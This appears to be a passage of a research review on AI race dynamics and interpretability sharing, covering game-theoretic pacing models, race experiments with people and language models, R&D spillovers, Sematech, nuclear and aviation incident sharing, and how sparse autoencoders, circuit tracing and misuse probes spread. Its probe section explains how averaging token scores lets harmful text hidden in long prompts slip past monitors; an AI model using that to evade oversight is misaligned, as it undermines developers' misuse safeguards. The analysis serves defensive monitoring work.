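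Han's developers either follow a fixed rule or copy their rival's last move. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which followed Amodei's September 2026 call to pace the frontier, models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate $g$. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits increase with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and decrease with its rival's at a lower rate $\beta$.

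In the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race until they reach the threshold and then advance at its speed. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are very far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind always races. The leader chooses how far to go before it lets the follower catch up, and it may choose to stop at once or never. If it stops above the threshold, it pauses completely, but if it stops on the threshold, it continues at speed $g$. The leader gives up its lead because the two firms can then grow together without risk. It would have much less reason to slow down if the follower were going to keep racing after drawing level.

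As a simple case, suppose $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, and the risk jumps to a constant rate $\lambda$ as soon as capability passes the threshold. Profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ when both firms race than when both pace. If $\lambda$ is below this amount, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. A firm that slows down alone loses growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is above that loss, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so both firms racing is not an equilibrium. Between these two values, either outcome can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

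| Speed of safety progress | Pacing impossible if λ is below | Racing impossible if λ is above | Outcome at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| g = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| g = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. It can also make racing less dangerous and so more attractive, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, as long as risk does not rise ever more steeply with distance above the threshold. However, if risk starts at zero and builds up steadily, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

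This model shows what safety research would be worth to the firms but not who would fund it, because neither firm pays for safety progress. With a discount rate of 3, increasing $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the value of permanent pacing by 19 percent for both firms. If firms could buy faster progress, each would benefit as much from the other's spending as from its own, and would have the same temptation to free-ride as in the spillover model.

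Pacing also requires firms to notice when a rival breaks away. In an extension of the model, firms can't see a rival's new capabilities until they are deployed. The longer the delay between development and deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion about the same kind of danger. Two players decide when to deploy a system worth $V$ at a cost of $I$. It is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise both players suffer a loss of $D$. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first and the player that follows get

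$$\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(1-\pi)D$$

The loss from a catastrophe, $D$, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so deploying first is better whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. With $I=10$, $D=100$ and $\pi=0.5$, a player deploys once the system is worth 20, although the player's own expected payoff is negative until the value reaches 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region".

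The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player who waits will face the same risk from its rival's deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may slow down too, so restraint can prevent the disaster, and a higher risk makes restraint more likely. Tan's account fits best when developers expect a rival to deploy whatever they do. The account is probably too pessimistic if developers can observe and respond to each other's moves.

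Safety research enters Tan's model only through time. The longer the players wait, the more likely the system is to be safe, and both learn at the same fixed rate. Tan sketches a version in which each player's spending on safety speeds up its own learning, with diminishing returns, but leaves the analysis to companion work. According to the sketch, unequal spending would give the safer player an extra motive to go first, because it would prevent a more dangerous deployment by its rival. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium:

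$$D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})$$

In the example above, suppose one player's system is safe with probability 0.8 and the other's with probability 0.5. The premium is then 30, three times the cost of deployment, and the safer player would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying first. If the safer player shared its safety methods and raised the rival's probability to 0.8, the premium would disappear, and neither would deploy until $V$ reached 12.5. They would still deploy far too early, since a player's expected payoff stays negative until $V$ reaches 37.5, but the range of reckless deployment would be much narrower.

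### How people and language models play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race, with 341 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, for the payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 worked out above. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

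The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and a tie split the prize. A winner, or either company in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Companies that never varied their choice could expect these payoffs:

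| Own choice, rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe, unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When constant unsafe play carries a 10 percent risk of a setback, it beats constant safe play, whether the rival always plays safe or always plays unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, it is better to match the rival. But players could mix safe and unsafe choices, which weakens the deterrent. Against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10 percent, even in the most dangerous treatment. That choice is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe.

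This may help explain why the main prediction failed. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would play safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found practically no difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a gambling task before the race, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the early results. The test statistics indicate that unsafe play was moderately more common at 10 percent than at the higher risks, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

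The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. Among people who had just played safe and were in an average race position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development has weaker support. After both players had played safe, people who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant ($p=0.048$), and not significant when the analysis left out people's first-round choices. Among those who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

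Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Setbacks also harmed only the company that suffered them, whereas most of the models involve shared disasters. People answered unsafe play with unsafe play, which is suggestive evidence at best about AI developers, but it fits the idea that safety depends partly on what each side expects of the other.

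*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human participants over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose safe development 44 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 83 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent, Claude Opus 5 67 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 46 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 17 to 27 percent.

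GPT-5.4-nano played safe about as often as people did, but unlike them, it did not respond mainly to its opponent's last move. Risk affected some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash never played safe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and did so 46 percent of the time when it was 90 percent, whereas GPT-5-nano mostly played safe at every level.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano's share of safe choices was 84, 73 and 78 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 16, 13 and 16 percent, so neither share rose or fell steadily as players were added. These results are not a good test of Armstrong's prediction about extra teams, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

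The models' choices may not reveal a stable attitude to safety. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, increased unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well have understood the game better, but a plausible sequence of moves does not prove that they did.

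### Safety methods that a rival can copy

Neither experiment let players spend money on safety research, and none of the models above lets a developer pay for safety knowledge that its rival can then use. Armstrong's teams and Han's developers choose how careful to be. Safety progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to shared knowledge, because both firms benefit from it, but it arrives from outside at a fixed rate. The models are therefore better evidence on whether developers will apply interpretability than on whether they will pay to develop it.

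A small extension of Armstrong's model can show what copying might do. Let full safety cost a team $\kappa$ units of capability, so its score is $c-\kappa s$. Two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and $e=0.5$. At first $\kappa=1$ for both, and then someone discovers a method that halves it. The same reasoning as before, in which the leader is as safe as it can be without inviting the runner-up to overtake, gives:

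| Who has the method | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.20 | 80% |
| Only the runner-up | 0.13 | 87% |
| Both teams | 0.40 | 60% |
| Only the leader | 1.00 | 0% |

It is better for both teams to have a method than for neither to have it. But a leader that keeps the method to itself can be completely safe and still stay ahead, because being the only team with the method has the same effect as a longer lead. Once the runner-up has it too, it can overtake the leader by giving up less safety, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay in front. If the runner-up discovers the method instead, giving it to the leader reduces the risk from 87 to 60 percent.

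The case for secrecy depends on moderate enmity. At $e=1$, the runner-up would overtake at any level of safety, so the leader gains nothing by keeping the method from it, and the risk is 80 percent whether or not the runner-up has it. If the runner-up shares, the risk still falls from 90 to 80 percent. Secrecy also looks worse if the firms can match each other's pace, because shared safety progress then reduces what both give up by holding back. The same is true if the leader is hurrying mainly because it fears its rival's system would be less safe.

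In both versions of the example, the trailing team has the clearest reason to publish. If a competitor behind Anthropic found a faster way to check its models, it would, on this reasoning, make the race safer by letting Anthropic use the method. The example assumes that the method saves time and adds nothing to capability. If a published finding also helped the runner-up build stronger models, it would shorten the lead $\Delta$, and the leader would have less room for precautions.

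## What sharing research did in other industries

The models don't determine how much other companies gain from a company's research, or whether those companies respond by doing more or less of their own. Economists have estimated both across large samples of American companies, most of them manufacturers. There is also evidence from chipmakers, self-driving car companies, nuclear operators and airlines on when competitors will share what they know.

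### What a company gains and loses from others' research

A competitor's research can teach a company something useful, but it can also take away its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* by using the fact that companies with similar technology do not always sell to the same customers. For example, a maker of medical scanners may learn from a maker of phone cameras without losing any sales to it.

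They measured similarity in technology from patents. Let $T_i$ be a list of the shares of firm $i$'s patents that fall in each of several hundred technology classes. The similarity of two firms is

$$\text{TECH}_{ij}=\frac{T_i\cdot T_j}{\lVert T_i\rVert\,\lVert T_j\rVert}$$

Two firms' similarity is 1 if they divide their patents among the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm has all its patents in a single class and another has half in that class and half in a second one, their similarity is 0.71. For each firm, Bloom and his co-authors added up the accumulated research of all other firms, weighted by this similarity, to represent what the firm could learn from them. They calculated a second total, weighted by how closely the firms' sales overlapped across industries, to represent the competition the firm faces from the others' research.

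With data up to 2001, they found that the gains from shared knowledge outweighed the losses to rivals, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company paying for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. Their coefficients imply the following effects on a firm when one of the two totals rises by 10 percent:

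| Effect on the firm's | Similar technology: simple estimate | Similar technology: tax-based estimate | Same markets: simple estimate | Same markets: tax-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | +3.1% | +1.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Sales from given inputs | +2.3% | +2.8% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Own research relative to sales | +1.2% | +1.9% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

A promising new technology may raise every firm's research and market value at the same time, even if no firm learns from another. The tax-based estimates address this problem by using only the differences in research that come from changes in state and federal tax credits.

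Lucking and colleagues estimate that additional research returns 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the company that pays for it. In an earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, they reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four. They call the calculation rough, but only a very large error would overturn the conclusion that companies do too little research.

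The leading AI developers use similar technology and sell to many of the same customers, so both the gain from shared knowledge and the loss of business to rivals should be strong among them. A firm's value rises by about 2.3 percent when both totals rise by 10 percent, according to the simple estimates. It rises by only 0.2 percent according to the tax-based estimates, because the loss of business almost cancels the gain from knowledge. A competitor could therefore learn a lot from Anthropic's research and still be barely better off. The effect of rivalry was strongest in pharmaceuticals, perhaps because companies there often develop close imitations of each other's drugs. The effects also changed over time. Between 1995 and 2004, a decade that included the dot-com boom, the effect of shared knowledge on market value was about 50 percent larger than in the late 1980s, and the effect of rivalry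 was more than a third smaller.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to Amodei's invitation. Firms tended to do slightly more research when others did more, whereas in the simpler model of two developers they would do less. (The article's text gives increases ten times as large as those in the table, but its own coefficients do not support them.) If its rivals did 10 percent more research, a developer that behaved like the average firm would do about 2 percent more. This is weak evidence for responding in kind and does not support matching a rival's budget. The data also cover all kinds of research, and patents are probably a poor guide to interpretability, where researchers share their methods mostly through papers and code.

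### Sematech

Fourteen American semiconductor companies that were losing ground to Japanese competitors formed a research consortium called Sematech in 1987. The US Department of Defense paid just under half of its annual budget of about $200 million. Each member contributed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Sematech worked on manufacturing technology, and its by-laws barred it from selling chips. Members could still do any research they liked on their own.

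Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, set out two reasons why companies might join such a consortium. It could commit them to research that each would otherwise leave to the others, in which case their total spending should rise. Or it could save them from all doing the same work, in which case their spending should fall. To see how large the saving might be, suppose that 14 members of equal size each contribute 1 percent of sales and the government matches the money. The consortium then has a budget equal to 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar it spends replaces $\theta$ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total research spending, including its contribution, falls by

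$$28\,\theta-1$$

percent of sales. At $\theta=0.1$, the member can drop research worth 2.8 percent of sales in return for a contribution of 1 percent, a saving of 1.8 percent.

Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip firms from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each firm's age and usual level of research and for industry-wide changes. Their sample of 71 firms included only six of the 14 members. After Sematech began, the members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, while other firms' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After these adjustments, membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. Irwin and Klenow settled on 1.4 percent, or roughly $300 million a year, which was 9 percent of the research spending of all the firms in their sample. In the formula above, this corresponds to a $\theta$ of about 0.09, which means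 that each dollar of consortium research replaced 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14.

Flamm and Wang rechecked these results in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found serious errors. The original article had swapped the results for research relative to sales with those for research relative to assets. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been a fall of 0.01. Another, which gave more weight to large firms, remained a fall of 1.53 points. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the results were still unstable. Among broad-based chipmakers, one method suggested that membership raised research spending by 1.2 percent of sales, while another suggested that membership lowered it by 2.3 percent. They concluded, with reservations, that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

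Irwin and Klenow thought spending fell because members had stopped duplicating each other's work, so the same knowledge cost them less. But companies also spend less when they free-ride, and then everyone ends up knowing less. Flamm and Wang point out that in standard models, a joint venture that shares all its results produces the smallest amount of useful research if each member decides for itself how much to pay, and the largest if members set their contributions together.

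Sematech's fixed contributions made it difficult for members to free-ride on one another, which favours the first reading. So does a small survey by Irwin and Klenow. Of the five current or former members that replied, three said Sematech had not affected their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year. Members kept paying after public funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than before. But none of this directly measures how much members learned, and Irwin and Klenow's estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to help. There is better evidence of free-riding by non-members, since Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan that found some signs that non-members' share prices also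 benefited from Sematech's technical announcements.

Joint research can increase total research spending. Flamm and Wang give the example of two companies that must complete the same preliminary work before starting their own projects. Suppose the preliminary work costs $30 million, each company's own project costs $50 million, and each project would bring in $70 million. Neither company would go ahead alone, because it would lose $10 million. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $65 million and earns $5 million, and total research spending rises from nothing to $130 million. Interpretability might work this way if shared tools made it worthwhile for each developer to study its own models.

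Sematech is a fairly good precedent for joint work on such tools. It worked on equipment and processes that every member needed, and left each company to design its own chips. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months, and several executives said its technology spread most easily through personal contact. This fits the argument that a company needs its own experts to benefit from others' research. But Sematech's members also had a common foreign competitor and a government willing to pay almost half the cost. A consortium that included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would join companies that compete mainly with each other. Even if it worked well, each company might spend less on interpretability, so total spending would be a poor measure of its success.

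### Crash data in the self-driving car industry

Self-driving cars are a closer match for AI in one respect, because the companies compete to build safer machine-learning systems. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they held video interviews of 50 to 90 minutes with 12 people from 12 organisations, including engineers, researchers and managers who worked on autonomous driving. Although the article describes the interviewees as company employees, three had academic affiliations, and one was a professor. Two members of the research team coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

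The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that cars from many companies were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data, the kind of duplication Sematech was meant to avoid. They worried about how much a competitor could learn from the data. A collection of crash records reveals which situations a company considers dangerous, how it labels them for training, which sensors it uses and where its software fails. It may also show who was legally to blame. They did not consider privacy a serious obstacle, since companies already blur faces and could do more.

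Companies also spend a great deal to find the useful moments in their recordings. One had employed 600 to 700 people to label data. The interviewees accepted that safe roads benefit everyone, but thought of the knowledge needed to make their cars safer as private property. One interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market.

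The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, which may have favoured people who were unusually willing to talk, so the wider industry could be even more secretive. The study also relied on what people said about sharing and did not observe their companies' decisions. It does show that people can recognise the public value of safety knowledge and still want to keep it from competitors.

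For AI developers, the parallel is strongest for records of failures. A detailed account of how a model deceived its testers may expose the developer to lawsuits and reveal how it trains and tests its models. Interpretability methods are easier to separate from such secrets, because a developer can demonstrate a new kind of probe on a freely available model without revealing anything about its own. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest similar workarounds for cars, such as common simulated tests and training methods that let companies improve a shared model without exchanging data. Several interviewees were also more willing to share with universities than with competitors.

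Volvo let other car manufacturers use its patented three-point seat belt without charge. A seat belt is a finished design that reveals little about the rest of the car, so Volvo's decision is a better precedent for releasing an interpretability tool than for sharing records of a model's failures.

### Nuclear operators and airlines

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with the same kind of valve. Their reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage, but the lesson from that incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

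In 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of failures and near misses and tells every operator about the important ones. About every two years, it also inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other utilities. INPO grades the plants and shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives, but it does not publish them.

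In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data through a programme run by MITRE, a nonprofit, so that each can compare its record with the industry's without seeing any competitor's.

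Both industries had a strong reason to share, because an accident at one company can hurt all the others. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its own reactors. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the aircraft at every airline that flew it. Suppose a competitor's accident would cost a company $100 million in new rules and lost customers, and sharing a safety finding would make the accident 5 percentage points less likely. Sharing would be worth $5 million to the company, so it would gain by sharing unless keeping the finding secret was worth more.

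For American nuclear utilities in 1979, such a secret was worth very little. Most were regional monopolies, and a safer reactor did not win them customers from another utility. Airlines are a more encouraging precedent because they compete fiercely, though mainly on prices, routes and service. They also buy similar aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so one airline's near miss is often relevant to another. AI developers are less favourably placed on both counts. A disaster caused by one company's model might well bring strict rules for all of them, but after an ordinary failure customers may switch to a competitor. And if Amodei is right that interpretability will sell, each developer gives up more by sharing it.

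Reporting also has to be safe for those who do it. NASA removes identifying details from the reports it receives. The US aviation regulator does not use them to punish people unless they involve a crime or an accident, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Sandhaus and colleagues cite non-punitive reporting, standard formats and clear rules about who manages the information as strengths of aviation's systems. INPO relies on confidentiality instead. It tells other operators what went wrong at a plant but does not publish its reports. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold reports on significant events at plants that INPO had given it voluntarily.

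AI developers could copy INPO's approach more easily than NASA's. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so competitors could probably guess which developer had written an anonymous report. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies are acting on what they learn. A precise description of how someone got past a model's safeguards could also help others do the same, a risk that is less serious in aviation.

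INPO can put pressure on a utility that performs badly. The mutual insurer that covers damage to American nuclear plants requires operators to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then severely criticised the utility's management to its board, and the two top executives soon left. The International Air Transport Association similarly requires its member airlines to pass a safety audit. A voluntary association of AI developers would have much less influence unless insurers, large customers or a regulator penalised companies that stayed out or ignored its findings.

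INPO's own effect is hard to measure. The average American reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

INPO and the aviation schemes mainly spread news of failures and good practice, so they are better models for sharing precautions than for funding research. A report that one kind of monitor misses attacks hidden in long prompts could help every developer, though each would still have to fix its own monitor. American utilities pay for joint research through a separate body, the Electric Power Research Institute. AI developers might also need separate bodies for sharing warnings and funding research, because a company that gladly warns its competitors of a danger might still refuse to help pay for methods those competitors could use to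 win its customers.

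## How interpretability methods passed from one developer to another

Nuclear operators and airlines set up special bodies to share what they learned. Interpretability researchers have mostly shared their methods without one, by publishing papers, releasing software, training newcomers and changing jobs. As a result, the leading developers use many of the same methods. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and probes each spread slightly differently, and their histories give some idea of how long a developer stays ahead after publishing and how often rivals are really responding to each other.

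### Sparse autoencoders

In September 2022 Anthropic published a study of superposition in very small networks. Three months later, Lee Sharkey and two co-authors proposed sparse autoencoders as a way to undo superposition. On 15 September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Sharkey and two others, all working outside the large developers, applied the method to two small open language models. On 4 October Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which broke 512 neurons of a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features.

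Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the usefulness of the method "in parallel with others". The dates support this, since the two papers appeared nineteen days apart, which is too short a time to plan, run and write up such a study. But Anthropic's paper describes the outside work as a response to Anthropic's earlier study of superposition, so the outside group started from Anthropic's account of the problem even though it reached the method independently.

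The large developers then tried the method on much bigger models. Anthropic reported on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024. OpenAI followed on 6 June with a study that found 16 million features in GPT-4. OpenAI was continuing the work of 2023 and could not have done the study in the 16 days after Anthropic's paper, though rivalry may have affected when it published.

OpenAI also changed the method. In the usual design, the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most features at zero but also weakens the ones that should be active. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with true strength $s$. The autoencoder chooses the strength $f$ that minimises

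$$(s-f)^2+\lambda f$$

and the best choice is $f=s-\lambda/2$. If $s=10$ and $\lambda=2$, it reports a strength of 9, and it underestimates every other strong feature in the same way. OpenAI dropped the penalty and simply kept the $k$ strongest features for each activation, setting the rest to zero. This "top-k" rule came from a machine-learning paper of 2013.

Google DeepMind published one solution to the same fault in April 2024, before OpenAI's paper, and another, called JumpReLU, on 19 July. A JumpReLU feature stays at zero until its strength passes a threshold that the autoencoder learns, and above the threshold it keeps its full strength. In the July paper, DeepMind compared this design with OpenAI's, which had been public for only six weeks. A team that is already training autoencoders can evidently test a rival's improvement quickly. Anthropic used JumpReLU in its circuit research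 in 2025.

Google DeepMind's larger contribution was Gemma Scope, released on 31 July 2024. It contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of Google models that anyone can download. It let researchers with little computing power study features without first training their own autoencoders. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covered the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

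### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder shows which concepts are active at one point in a model, but not how the model got from one concept to the next. A transcoder is a similar network that helps with this by predicting the output of one of the model's processing steps from its input, using a small number of features. Researchers can study the transcoder in place of the step.

In June 2024 Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda showed how to find circuits with transcoders. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the influence of feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same word, is

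$$A_{ij}=f_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this prompt, $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the activations, and $e_j$ is the direction feature $j$ responds to. If $f_i=4$ and $d_i\cdot e_j=0.5$, feature $i$ adds 2 to feature $j$. The term in brackets is the same for every prompt, so researchers can separate the model's fixed connections from what happens on a particular prompt. An ordinary neuron layer does not allow such a clean separation.

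Anthropic had tried a similar idea in its informal notes of January 2024. Its two main circuit papers built on the published outside work and changed the design. Its research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists them under March 2025, nine months after the transcoder paper. In an ordinary transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers may need a separate feature in each. Anthropic let a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, so one feature could replace all ten. It used these "cross-layer transcoders" to diagram how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answered particular prompts.

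Two months later, Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools that participants in its fellowship programme had written with Decode Research, a nonprofit that runs a public website for exploring features. One of the first models the tools supported was Google's Gemma 2, for which they used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma Scope. This let anyone trace circuits in a Google model with Anthropic's method.

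Researchers at several organisations took this up. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, lists a joint report called *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Its authors include Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Google DeepMind also trained cross-layer transcoders on its own open models and released them for free in Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after Anthropic had described the design.

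### Probes in production

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes in 2016, and developers began using them to monitor commercial models in 2025 and 2026.

Two papers from January 2026 describe such systems. One is by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The other is by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, at Anthropic, and its first author is the same Hoagy Cunningham who had worked on sparse autoencoders as an outsider in 2023. The two companies had settled on similar arrangements:

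| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main study | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Misuse the probe looks for | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Text it checks | The user's request | The request and the reply, while the model writes it |
| Activations | One middle layer | All layers gave the best results |
| Passed on to a language model for a second check | About 8% at the best setting tested | About 5.5% of live traffic |

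Both also had to decide how to combine scores from many tokens. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and the probe gives ten consecutive harmful tokens a score of 10 each and all the others 0. The average is 0.01, so an averaging probe would miss the attack. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but would also flag any harmless prompt in which one token scored 10.

Anthropic researchers proposed a moving average in 2025. If $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, the running value is

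$$m_t=\tfrac{1}{2}z_t+\tfrac{1}{2}m_{t-1}$$

and the prompt's score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. Google DeepMind's preferred probe instead takes the highest average over any ten tokens in a row, giving more weight to the tokens that the probe has learned to consider relevant. Without those weights, the three methods compare as follows:

| Score for the prompt | Ten harmful tokens in a row | One stray token |
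|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Highest moving average | 9.99 | 5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 10 | 1 |

With a threshold of 4, the moving average would flag both prompts, while the ten-token average would flag only the attack. Consistent with this, when Google DeepMind tested Anthropic's 2025 design on Gemini, the moving average wrongly flagged about 14 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with about 1 percent for the new probe. Anthropic had changed its design by then. It trained its January 2026 probe using averages over 16 tokens and switched to a moving average for monitoring because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

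Google DeepMind developed its probe partly as a continuation of Anthropic's 2025 work, but in parallel with Anthropic's newer system. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the newer Anthropic paper, but they could hardly have built their probe in response to it, because the two papers appeared in the same month and the Google DeepMind findings had already informed the probes in Gemini. Both companies also drew on a June 2025 paper by Alex McKenzie and co-authors, produced through LASR Labs, a London training programme. Google DeepMind took the idea of a sliding window from it. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues describe their training method, which concentrates on the most suspicious tokens, as closely related to McKenzie's.

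Checking everything with a method that uses little compute and sending only suspicious cases to a model that uses more is an old idea in machine learning. OpenAI had described a two-stage monitor in 2025, although its first stage only checked whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic such as biology. Such resemblances are poor evidence of copying, because three companies that wanted to monitor huge amounts of text at low cost had good reason to arrive at the same arrangement.

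### How long the gaps were

The main steps in the three histories were:

| Earlier work | Later work | Gap | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers' sparse autoencoders, September 2023 | Anthropic's first, October 2023 | 19 days | Parallel |
| Anthropic's features in Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | OpenAI's features in GPT-4, June 2024 | 16 days | Parallel |
| OpenAI's top-k rule, June 2024 | Google DeepMind's test of it against JumpReLU, July 2024 | 6 weeks | Response |
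| Transcoder circuits, June 2024 | Anthropic's circuit tracing, March 2025 | 9 months | Continuation |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing, March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 9 months | Continuation |
| McKenzie's probes, June 2025 | Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's probes, January 2026 | 7 months | Continuation |

The shortest gaps between two teams' publications are the weakest evidence of how fast knowledge spreads, because the later team had usually started before the earlier one published. When one team clearly built on another's design, its own work typically followed seven to nine months later. The exception was a test that took less time because it needed only a small change to a project already under way.

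These figures measure the time between publications, not how long a company had a method to itself. Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 when *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described the method on 7 May. A company that adopts another's method may also use it internally for months before publishing anything, or never publish. The table also includes only methods that caught on. For those, a developer with a good team seems to lose much of its technical lead within a year of publishing.

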